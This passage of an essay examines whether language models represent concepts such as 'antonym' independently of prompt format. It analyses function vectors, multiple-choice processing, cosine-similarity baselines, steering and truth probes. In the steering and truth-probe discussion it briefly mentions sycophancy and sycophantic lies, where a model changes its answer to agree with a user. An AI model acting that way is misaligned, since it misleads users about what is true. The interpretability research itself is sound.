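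Cohen Kadosh and Walsh reply that similar effects can come from different neurons. The smallest unit of a brain scan contains about 1.25 million neurons, so two populations can easily look like one. Equal distance effects for digits and words suggest that numbers are spaced the same way in both formats, with 8 closer to 6 than to 2. One shared code would have this spacing, but so would two separate codes with the same layout.

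A finer method relies on the fact that neurons respond less to something repeated. If they respond less to the word "eight" after the digit 8, the two probably share neurons. Cohen Kadosh, Cohen Kadosh and colleagues used this method in *Notation-dependent and -independent representations of numbers in the parietal lobes* and found an abstract representation in the left parietal lobe and a notation-dependent one in the right. A later experiment cast doubt on the abstract representation in the left lobe. Participants saw the digit 7 for 45 seconds and then compared pairs of numbers while magnetic pulses stimulated the left intraparietal sulcus. The pulses affected their decisions about digits but not about number words. When participants had seen a number word first, the pattern reversed.

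This still doesn't settle the matter. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh allow that both kinds of representation may coexist, or that separate groups of neurons may be so well connected that activity in one quickly spreads to the other. They propose that the brain first forms a notation-specific representation automatically and then, if the task requires it, a shared one.

The answer also depends on the brain region. In one experiment, monkeys learned over several months to match digits with numbers of dots. Neurons in the parietal cortex responded mainly to either the digits or the dots, but some in the prefrontal cortex responded to both. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh don't accept these responses as abstract representations, because they think the prefrontal cortex performs operations on numbers and does not represent them. Samborska, Butler and colleagues, in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus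 and prefrontal cortex*, found a similar division in mice. Unlike neurons in the hippocampus, neurons in the prefrontal cortex kept similar representations across problems with the same structure but different physical layouts.

Several commentators were unconvinced. Daniel Ansari argued that children learn what digits mean by linking them to number words and quantities they already know, which makes a common meaning more plausible. He suggested that the differences between notations could lie in these links. Cantlon and colleagues pointed out that infants and animals match quantities across sight and sound without symbols or instructions, so abstraction is unlikely to be only a deliberate strategy. On the other side, Campbell and Metcalfe noted that educated adults report strategies such as counting up to 50% more often for "six + seven" than for 6 + 7. Because the notation changes how people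 solve the problem, it would be misleading to treat the difference as purely one of code.

*Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* reports that researchers have still not reached a consensus. This is partly because the two camps have sometimes tested different things, and equal distance effects are compatible with separate populations of neurons.

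### The argument from orthogonality

The case that a language model uses no abstract concept of "antonym" has four premises and two conclusions:

- P1. Function vectors for one concept are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.
- P2. The two formats pose the same task.
- P3. If function vectors held a format-independent representation of the concept, their cosine similarity across formats would be high.
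- C1. Therefore, function vectors hold no such representation.
- P4. If the model used a format-independent representation to answer, it would be in the function vectors.
- C2. Therefore, the model uses none.

P2 is needed because vectors for different tasks ought to differ, so orthogonality would then be unremarkable.

The argument is valid as long as "format-independent representation" means the same thing throughout. If it means strict invariance, P3 is true by definition, since identical vectors have a cosine of 1, and P1 is enough to refute strict invariance. If it means equivariance, P3 is false as a general claim, because the rotated toy model has a cosine of exactly 0 for every concept. For the second notion, whether P3 is true depends on how large the format component is. Since C2 is about what the model uses, P4 has to justify generalizing from a handful of attention heads to the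 whole model.

Opiełka and colleagues don't endorse all of this. P1 is their own finding. They assume something like P2 when they say they vary only the surface format and keep the relation between question and answer the same. But they also acknowledge that multiple choice requires extra steps, such as comparing the options and selecting a label. They defend P3 by appealing to the linear representation hypothesis. In the 2025 preprint, they had called their exclusive focus on linear representations a key limitation.

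Their version of C1 is more moderate. They accept that function vectors capture some abstract information about the task, and deny only that this information is available in the same linear form in every format. "Antonym in multiple-choice format", as they put it, is less abstract than "antonym" but more abstract than a record of the particular words in the prompt.

They report that the model does have abstract, format-independent representations of concepts, in a different set of attention heads whose summed output they call a concept vector. They say only that models "appear" to solve these tasks by more format-specific means, and may not rely primarily on their most abstract representations.

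They leave open whether P4 holds. One of their hypotheses is that the concept heads detect the task and the function vector heads carry it out. If so, the model uses a format-independent representation outside the function vectors, and P4 is false. The other is that the concept heads are a backup that normally doesn't affect the answer, in which case P4 could still hold for ordinary prompts.

### One vector for each concept and format

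Some theoretical work on in-context learning assumes that the model retrieves a single vector a_f for each function f, such as "give the antonym". Opiełka and colleagues argue that the vector also depends on the format φ and should be written a(f, φ). Their study covers seven concepts in three formats, so there would be seven vectors under the first account and up to 21 under the second.

This notation leaves open how the format enters. There are at least three possibilities:

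- a(f, φ) = c_f + b_φ, a concept component plus a format component
- a(f, φ) = R_φ c_f, a concept component that each format transforms in its own way
- a separate vector for every pair, with no rule that connects them

Near-orthogonality is compatible with all three, but they have very different implications for abstraction. Under the first two, the model has something that corresponds to "antonym" in general. Under the third, "antonym in multiple choice" and "antonym in open questions" are no more related to each other than either is to plurals.

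Opiełka and colleagues call function vectors equivariant, in contrast to invariant concept vectors, based on steering results like those for "salty". They use the word loosely, to mean that the effect of steering changes with the format, but not necessarily by the same rule for every concept.

One of their results does suggest a general format component. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry a signal for foreign languages in general, as one would expect if part of the vector were common to many tasks.

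The first possibility makes a prediction that researchers could check:

a(antonym, MC) = a(antonym, open) + a(plural, MC) − a(plural, open)

This is the same arithmetic as in the "king" and "queen" example, with concept and format in place of rank and gender. A close match between the predicted and actual vectors would not be enough, because function vectors within a format are so similar that the plural vector from multiple choice is already a good guess for the antonym vector in that format. The prediction would have to be more accurate than that guess, and Opiełka and colleagues do not report this comparison.

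## Whether multiple choice changes the format or the task

According to P2, an open-ended prompt and a multiple-choice prompt pose the same task. The relation between question and answer is the same, since "hour" is the intended opposite of "minute" in both formats. But multiple choice changes what the model has to do by the last token, where function vectors come from. The model has to compare four options and give a letter unrelated to the concept, rather than produce the correct word. If "hour" and "retail" swapped places, the answer to the same question would be (c). If this is a different task, near-orthogonality is weak evidence about the concept.

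### How a model gets to a letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the format by itself, using questions they wrote to be trivial apart from the format. In one, the model reads that corn is yellow and then chooses corn's colour from yellow, grey, blue and pink, labelled A to D. The model only has to match "yellow" to its letter, a step known as symbol binding. They also used two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (sentence completions).

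They located this step by activation patching. They took a question that a model correctly answered with A, and a second version with the correct option moved to B. Then they copied the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying an early layer did not change the answer, but copying layer 24 changed it from A to B. A single attention head in that layer caused this change. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the answer letter, again through a few heads, while the perceptrons raised all four letters about equally. The important layers were much the same for the colour questions and for HellaSwag, although HellaSwag was far harder for the model.

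When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the same model took more layers to reach the right labels. Its middle layers favoured A to D, which were not among the options, and it switched only at layer 29. Based on a related experiment with numbered options, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 its label.

The last token has to get this information from earlier in the prompt. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a vector computed at the current token (the query) matches one computed at the earlier token (the key). Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, scored each option by the match between the query at the last token and the key at the line break after the option. On a question about which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*, a head in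 layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B attended strongly to the line break after "Madonna", the correct option. The researchers call such heads select-and-copy heads. When they switched off all the heads that picked the correct option more often than chance, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

Tulchinskii and colleagues report that these heads select the same option whatever the labels are. Heads that attend to the labels themselves may be less consistent. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, attention in such heads varied with the set of labels.

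A model reads the options in order, so the line break after an option is the first position where it has seen the whole option. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested what the residual stream contains at that position. They trained linear probes, which are decoders like those Bernardi and colleagues fitted to neurons, on school science questions in two models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. From the middle layers on, a probe predicted fairly well whether the model would choose the option that had just ended. Without retraining, the same probe perfectly separated right from wrong options in the later layers on questions about an object's colour. The signal therefore seems to mean "this is the right option" regardless of what the question is about.

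Wong and colleagues next tested whether the model had already chosen a letter at that point. They shuffled the letters but kept the options in their original order, so the third option might be labelled A. Just after the last option, a probe could still read the winning option's position from the middle layers, but a probe for its letter failed. At the end of the prompt, "Answer: (", the letter was readable in late layers and the position no longer was. They conclude that the model first selects an option and only later binds it to a letter, and they report patching experiments that support this order.

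Because binding is a separate step, a model can identify the right answer and still give the wrong letter. Every model that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested named the right colour 100% of the time when their colour questions were open-ended, yet some did badly when the same colours were lettered options. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to near 100% on the multiple-choice version between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, so it seems to have learned the format quite suddenly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single attention head for HellaSwag picked the right option for 64.0% of the questions, while the model's own answers were right for only 39.2%. Gaps like these don't show that a model represents the concept differently in the two formats, because the error can arise after the model has used the concept to identify the answer.

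### What the vector at the bracket contains

These findings suggest an objection to comparing function vectors across formats. Suppose the model has already picked out "hour" by the time it reaches the end of the list of options for "minute". At the bracket, it then only has to find the letter of that option, which is the same step for antonyms, plurals and every other concept. In the open-ended prompt, the model has to turn "hairy" into its opposite at the last token. The comparison would then be between a step that needs the concept and one that does not, so a cosine near 0 would be unsurprising. This would also help explain why function vectors for different concepts are so similar within multiple choice.

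The strongest form of this claim can't be right, because the concept is present at the bracket. On multiple-choice prompts, the three heads that rank highly in every format give outputs that group by concept.

The way researchers select the heads is also evidence against the idea that they merely fetch the letter of the chosen option. Opiełka and colleagues placed the correct option at random among the four, so the mean output they patch in can't contain the right letter for any particular item. If patching it into a corrupted antonym prompt makes (b) more likely for "minute", the mean probably carries something useful for all antonym items, such as which relation to look for. A head that merely fetches the letter should rank low.

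This reply has a gap, however, because the causal indirect effect does not subtract any increase in the probability of the wrong letters. A head that made all four letters more likely would also raise the right one, so some heads could rank highly for multiple choice because they promote the format. These heads would produce nearly the same vector for every concept.

Where the relation is needed depends on what the query at the bracket matches. If it matches the key of a word opposite to "minute", the relation has to be present at the last token. If it matches a general signal for "right option", the relation may have been used only at the line breaks. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the match as semantic, which fits the first account better. Wong and colleagues' probes transfer from science questions to colours, which fits the second. Neither group studied antonyms or checked whether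 its heads were also function vector heads, so the question remains open.

### Multiple choice with a word as the answer

Opiełka and colleagues ran a control that removes the letters. The options for "unveil" are "optional", "mild", "sturdy" and "conceal", each on its own line without a label, and the model has to respond with the word "conceal". The control changes some of the differences between the formats and keeps others:

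| | Open-ended | Multiple choice with letters | Multiple choice with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A word | A letter | A word |
| Correct word in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Options to compare | No | Yes | Yes |
| End of the prompt | "A:" | "Response: (" | "Response:" |

Function vectors from the multiple-choice prompts still clustered by format. Their separation from open-ended prompts therefore does not depend on letters or the opening bracket, so symbol binding can't fully explain it.

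But most of the objection still applies despite this control. The model can still choose an option before it reaches the last token and then copy the chosen word instead of fetching a letter, which is no more specific to antonyms. An open-ended prompt has no options to copy, so the model has to retrieve "smooth" or "hairless" from what it learned in training. The multiple-choice prompts also still contain the words "Instruction" and "Response", so a purely cosmetic difference could contribute to the clusters too.

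The control covers only Llama 3.1 70B and, like the main comparison, does not include an average cosine between question types, so it is hard to judge whether removing the letters brought the vectors somewhat closer to the open-ended ones. For example, if the cosine had risen from 0.05 to 0.4, the format clusters would still be visible, but the letters would account for a good part of the gap.

A better control would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of layout. Some of Todd and colleagues' tasks, such as picking the fruit from a list of fruit and animals, involve choosing but use the ordinary "Q:" and "A:" layout. If the function vectors for these tasks resembled those for multiple-choice antonyms more than those for open-ended antonyms, choosing would probably be what separates the clusters. If they resembled the open-ended vectors more, layout would be the better explanation.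 Opiełka and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Written instructions in place of examples

Another way to test the objection is to change how the prompt conveys the task while keeping the answer the same. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by comparing solved examples with written instructions. For instance, one prompt lists countries with their capitals, such as Japan and Tokyo or Chile and Santiago, while the other reads "Map a country to its capital city". Both prompts then end with the same question about Egypt and "A:", so the answer is Cairo either way and neither prompt has letters or options that the other lacks.

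Davidson and colleagues used 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets, which include five of the seven concepts in the study by Opiełka and colleagues (all but the categorical and causal ones). A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, generated instructions from examples of each task. For antonyms, these included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each task.

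Building function vectors from instructions requires a new kind of corrupted prompt, because there are no examples to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length: a string of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They then ranked the heads by their average indirect effect over the three kinds of text. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts with neither examples nor instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

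The heads behind the two kinds of vector were mostly different. The top 20 for examples and the top 20 for instructions had 7 heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share far fewer, on average about 0.6 in the smaller models, which have 672 heads, and about 0.4 in the larger ones, which have 1,024.

The difference does not show up in accuracy. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models with only 4 shared heads, but it answered 84.6% of questions correctly with ten examples and 85.1% with instructions.

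Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors to the residual stream together. This worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models, but not in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the layer they had fixed in advance seemed unsuitable. They take the gain as evidence that the vectors carry different information. As a control, they added the same vector twice, and for some models and tests this worked about as well as adding the two different ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from making a larger total change to the residual stream. The control did less well when they chose the best layer for each model or tested a vector in the setting it did not come from, so the two vectors probably do carry some different information, but it is hard to say how much.

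In another experiment, they built hybrid vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other kind. If examples and instructions relied on a common mechanism, this swap should barely reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell in every case, though usually by less when the heads were selected with instructions and the outputs came from examples. Heads chosen to be unrelated to either kind of vector brought accuracy down to the baseline or below, so the hybrids did retain some useful information.

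Davidson and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the effect each set of heads has in the other setting. These are the average causal indirect effects in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Heads selected with | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The instruction heads have an effect of 0.37 with examples, while the example heads have an effect of 0.19 with instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that following instructions draws on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, and that the reverse is less true. But the top heads generally have larger effects with examples. The instruction heads achieve 25% of the effect of the heads selected for examples, and the example heads achieve 28% of the effect of the heads selected for instructions. In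 the other three main models, the same calculation gives 16% to 23% for the instruction heads and 33% to 50% for the example heads, which reverses the asymmetry. I would rely on the accuracy results here and treat the explanation as unsettled.

The accuracy results still point to an asymmetry, but these effects don't explain it well.

For the shared heads, Davidson and colleagues compared the mean outputs by cosine similarity. As expected, short and long instructions produced more similar outputs than instructions and examples did. The similarity between instructions and examples was generally higher in later layers. Some convergence near the end of the model is natural because both prompts lead to the same answers. This reason doesn't apply to an open-ended prompt and a multiple-choice prompt answered with letters, because their answers differ.

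These results weaken the objection that function vectors differ between formats only because multiple choice adds the work of choosing and labelling. The important heads differ considerably even when the question, the answer and the end of the prompt are identical. However, inferring a task from examples is different work from reading a description of it, and the two rankings also used different corrupted prompts, which could account for some of the difference in heads. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. They also don't report a cosine between complete function vectors, so their result can't be compared directly with the near-orthogonality of open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. P2 therefore holds for the relation between question and answer but not for the work at the last token, and nobody has yet measured how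 much of the near-orthogonality comes from that extra work.

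## What cosine similarity can and cannot show

The argument that near-orthogonal function vectors show a lack of abstraction also relies on P3, the premise that function vectors containing the same format-independent concept would have a high cosine similarity across formats. Whether P3 is true depends on how much of each vector the concept makes up.

### How close to zero is chance?

Two vectors with unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly 0, so "nearly orthogonal" needs a baseline. One baseline is the cosine between a fixed vector u and a vector v pointing in a random direction, both of length 1, in a space with d dimensions. If the first axis lies along u, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine is as likely to be positive as negative,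 so it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

In the 8,192-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.011. But a function vector can only point in some of the stream's directions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads per layer, or 128 dimensions per head. A single head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, and the sum of five heads' outputs lies in one of at most 640.

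| Where the vectors can point | Dimensions | Standard deviation of a chance cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the stream of Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 |
| Anywhere in the stream of Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| Sum of five heads with 128 dimensions each | at most 640 | at least 0.04 |
| One head with 128 dimensions | at most 128 | at least 0.09 |

These are lower limits because real activations don't spread evenly across their dimensions. If the outputs of one head varied mainly along 30 directions, the standard deviation would be about 0.18.

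Opiełka and colleagues used vectors from a single head for the similarity matrices of the two smaller models. With these vectors, a cosine of 0.15 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts would be less than two standard deviations from 0, so it could easily be due to chance. With five heads, the same cosine would be almost four standard deviations from 0.

The large number of prompts does not make the comparison between formats much more precise. There are 245,000 ways to pair an open-ended prompt with a multiple-choice one, but in Llama 3.1 70B the vectors within a question type point in nearly the same direction, with a mean cosine of 0.90. The 245,000 cosines are therefore close to repeated measurements of one angle between the average open-ended vector and the average multiple-choice vector.

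Opiełka and colleagues report that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal to each other even within a format, and they take this to suggest that the model keeps abstract and format-specific task representations in distinct subspaces. That may be true, but the two kinds of vector come from different heads, and we would expect a cosine near 0 by default between vectors from unrelated heads.

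### A constructed example

How low can the cosine be if the concept is represented in exactly the same way in both formats? The numbers in this example are made up, but they reproduce the 0.90 within a question type. Each vector is the sum of a format component of length 3 and a concept component of length 1. All the components are at right angles to each other, and the concept component is identical in both formats. With two concepts, four coordinates are enough:

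| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Plural | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

Every vector has length √10. The two open-ended vectors have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, although they represent different concepts. The two antonym vectors have a cosine of 1/10 = 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees, which most people would call nearly orthogonal. Yet the third coordinate represents "antonym" the same way in both formats.

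If multiple choice instead has two coordinates of its own for the concepts, the antonym vector becomes (3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) in open questions and (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) in multiple choice. The concept then has nothing in common across the two formats. The cosine within a format is still 0.90, but the cosine between the two antonym vectors falls from 0.10 to 0.

The raw cosine similarity across formats differs by only 0.10 between a model that represents the concept identically in both and one that represents it in two unrelated ways. For vectors from a single attention head, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about that size.

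This limit does not depend on the made-up coordinates. If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the average of the vectors in one format has a squared length equal to the mean cosine within that format, which is 0.90. The remaining 0.10 comes from everything that differs between prompts in the same format, including the concept and the particular query word. So the mean cosine for same-concept pairs from different formats can exceed the mean for all cross-format pairs by about 0.10 at most.

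P3 is therefore false for the function vectors of Llama 3.1 70B. The concept makes up so little of each vector that even representing it identically in both formats could not have produced a high cosine similarity. A high value would mainly have shown that the two format components were alike.

### Tests that separate the two cases

One remedy is to compare the average cosine for same-concept pairs with the average for different-concept pairs, where each pair spans the two formats. These averages are 0.10 and 0 in the first version of the example, and both are 0 in the second. Taking the difference also removes the effect of any overlap between the formats themselves. If the two format components were not quite orthogonal and added 0.05 to every cosine between formats, the averages in the first version would be 0.15 and 0.05, and the difference would still be 0.10. The same-concept average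 alone isn't enough, because the entire 0.15 could come from the formats.

Another remedy is centring, which means subtracting each format's average vector from the vectors in that format before computing the cosine. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, classifies cosine similarity as unaffected by rescaling but affected by translation, so subtracting a fixed vector can change the result greatly. In the first version of the example, the average open-ended vector is (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and the average multiple-choice vector is (0, 3, 0.5, 0.5). After subtraction, the antonym vector is (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) in both formats, and the cosine rises from 0.10 to 1. In the second version, the cosine stays at 0.

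| Cosine between | Concept component shared | Concept component changes direction |
|---|---|---|
| Different concepts, same format | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same concept, different formats | 0.10 | 0 |
| Different concepts, different formats | 0 | 0 |
| Same concept, different formats, after centring | 1 | 0 |

Centring also gives a sensible answer when the concept components in the two formats are only partly aligned. If the cosine between them were 0.6, the raw cosine would be 0.06 and the centred cosine would be 0.6.

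The centred vectors in a format add up to zero, so if the formats share a representation, the cosine between different concepts would be −1 with two concepts and −1/6 with seven, rather than 0. The query word also affects each vector, and this variation can account for much of what remains once the format component is removed. Researchers would do better to average the vectors from the 50 prompts for each concept first.

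A centred cosine of 0 would rule out the simplest account, in which the vector is a fixed concept component plus a format component, but the representation could still be equivariant. The toy model with the quarter turn is equivariant and has a centred cosine of 0.

A third option is cross-format decoding, the readout test that Bernardi and colleagues applied to monkeys' neurons. A simple rule for open-ended prompts is "antonym if the third coordinate is larger than the fourth". In the first version of the example, this rule also works perfectly for multiple-choice prompts. In the second version, both coordinates are 0 for every multiple-choice prompt, so the rule gives no answer.

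In the constructed example, a linear rule reads the concept in both formats even though the cosine between the whole vectors is only 0.10. Near-orthogonality therefore does not justify the conclusion that Opiełka and colleagues draw from it in an appendix, that any abstract representation "is not linearly accessible in a format-invariant way".

The same problem could affect their inference about the three heads with a large causal effect in every format. These heads' outputs are similar within multiple choice, which suggests that their format component is also large.

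Their paper includes none of the three tests, and nobody appears to have published centred cosines for function vectors as of October 2026. The 1,050 vectors from the original study would be enough to run all three. Centring could plausibly help, since *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a format shift that is largely the same across 1,036 concepts, though for a different kind of vector.

### Does cosine predict what a vector does?

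Even if cosine similarity misses small shared components, it might still be useful in practice for predicting whether a vector from one setting works in another.

For 4,032 ordered pairs of wordings of the same task, Nadaf compared the cosine similarity between the two wordings' function vectors with the accuracy of the first wording's vector when used in the second. The correlation over all tasks ranged from −0.20 to +0.13, depending on the model. An earlier study of only three tasks had found −0.57, but two of those tasks barely worked.

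Nadaf also found that the task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in accuracy (R²). Adding the cosine increased this by at most 1.1 percentage points. How well the source vector worked in its own wording was a far better predictor than the cosine, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

A high cosine did not guarantee high accuracy. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Nadaf counted 4,616 cases with a cosine above 0.80 and an accuracy below 40%, apparently counting the same pair at several layers. But the 40% threshold is strict for some tasks. The vectors for synonyms and object colours reached only about 36% accuracy in their own wording, so they were unlikely to exceed 40% in another.

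These results come from a single-author preprint and don't cover multiple choice. Nadaf's wordings are also fairly similar, and many of the cosines are high. If all the cosines lie in a narrow range, we should expect a weak correlation, and the correlation may not be weak for vectors that are close to orthogonal.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports data on vectors that differ more. Raj used contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference between a model's activations on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, and adds the result to the residual stream. The seven behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj steered four models with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another, always with an added vector 20% as long as a typical residual stream vector. Over seven depths, this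 gave 1,176 measurements.

Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two behaviours' vectors and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes. Cosine was therefore a weak guide to whether steering one behaviour would increase or decrease another, and practically no guide to how much. This is only indirect evidence about function vectors, because Raj compared different behaviours rather than different formats of one concept.

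Two vectors can have the same effect on a model even if their cosine similarity is zero. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) searched for steering vectors that make a model write code, keeping each new one orthogonal to the earlier ones, and found more than 800.

Orthogonal vectors can all have a component along the same direction. Suppose a single direction in the residual stream causes the model to write code, and each of 800 orthogonal vectors has the same small cosine with it. The squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1, so each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A long enough vector might steer the model even with so small a component. But averaging the vectors should then strengthen that component relative to the rest, and an average of the first 20 vectors did not steer the model effectively. It seems more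 likely that quite different changes to the activations can lead to the same behaviour in later layers.

Two vectors can have a cosine similarity near 0 and still have the same effect on the output. Nadaf also cites work by Braun and colleagues that is closer to the question of formats, in which different types of prompt produced steering vectors with distinct directions but comparable effects.

### The dispute over truth probes

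Researchers in a neighbouring field, truth probing, have also disagreed about what orthogonality means. A truth probe is a linear decoder that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement or answer is true. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so one can compare two probes by the cosine between their weight vectors.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven question sets to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The sets ranged from general knowledge to biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well between some of the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal.

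Calling a cosine of 0.5 "near-orthogonal" is a loose use of the word. That cosine is an angle of 60 degrees, and in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B it is about 30 standard deviations above the average for random directions. So "near-orthogonal" for truth probes and "nearly orthogonal" for function vectors may describe quite different results.

Azizian and colleagues found that probes with a higher cosine similarity transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, but cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variance. The correlation can't establish that the geometry causes the transfer failures, though the researchers take it as evidence of this.

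They also tried to build a probe for each question set from the best weighted sum of the probes for the other six. It performed worse than a probe trained on the set itself. They conclude that the direction for each set lies outside the space that the other sets' directions span. This is stronger evidence than the cosines because it measures how well the probes perform.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that dissimilar probes do not establish separate representations. They trained probes on five types of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Yet for most pairs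 of types, the cosine similarity between the two probes was near 0, whether or not a probe trained on one type worked well on the other.

The explanation that Ying and colleagues give is that the activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, fewer than 200 out of 8,192 even by their more cautious figure. A probe's weights along the other directions make almost no difference to its scores, because there is hardly anything there to multiply. But those weights count fully in the cosine, and they can differ between probes for no good reason. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the data vary along it:

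cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. If all coordinates vary equally and independently, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

For example, suppose two probes are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the data vary independently along the three coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1. The ordinary cosine is 1/10 = 0.10. Weighting each coordinate by its variance raises it to 100/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.92, because the probes agree on the first coordinate, which accounts for most of the variance.

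The weighted cosine predicted performance on another domain with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. On five kinds of simulated data, R² was at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine and between 0.01 and 0.55 for the ordinary one.

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation for future work, but part of it follows from the formula. The weighted cosine divides the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of their standard deviations, so it is the ordinary correlation between those scores. One of the probes was trained on the domain in question and is almost always right there, so another probe whose scores rise and fall with its scores will also do well. An R² of 0.98 is still impressive, but the measure is much closer to a test of performance than to a comparison of directions.

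Applying the same formula to function vectors would be risky. A probe reads activations, so directions in which they vary little can't make much difference to its output. But the model adds a function vector to its activations, and this may well have an effect even in a direction in which they usually vary little.

Another difficulty is choosing the data used to compute Σ. If Σ comes from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts together, the difference between the formats is the largest source of variance. In the first version of the constructed example, weighting by the combined data changes the cosine between the two antonym vectors from 0.10 to about −0.98, although their concept components are identical. Weighting by the variance within one format gives a cosine of 1, the same as centring.

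The two groups may both be right about truth in their own data. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether a model's own answers were correct, on tasks as different as biology and arithmetic, while Ying and colleagues mostly used statements written for the purpose. Ying and colleagues also found that their probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. The same was true when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

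However, a probe they trained on all the domains together performed well on each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. They then removed this direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. This produced several orthogonal directions, each of which separated true from false in every domain. Orthogonality therefore doesn't show that two probes detect different things, just as it didn't show that the "write code" vectors did different things.

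A single probe's success on all domains is limited evidence of a common representation, because a sum of several task-specific directions can look like one general direction. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their question sets, and it was only slightly worse than the separate probes, but adding up the separate probes worked about as well. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility for their own probes, partly because of a steering experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general direction made it favour them slightly less. However, the questions were all about facts, which gives an advantage to directions from factual domains.

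A decoder for "antonym" trained on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts together could mislead in the same way. It could succeed by adding a direction that works only for open-ended questions to one that works only for multiple choice. Researchers can avoid this by training the decoder on one format and testing it on the other.

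## Concept vectors: attention heads that group prompts by concept

According to P4, if the model used a format-independent representation to answer, it would be in the function vectors. But a function vector contains the outputs of only a few attention heads, such as five of the 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B, so a format-independent representation could easily be elsewhere. Activation patching is unsuited to finding it because patching selects heads by their effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also ranked the heads by how similar each head's outputs are for prompts that share a concept.

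### Scoring a head with four prompts

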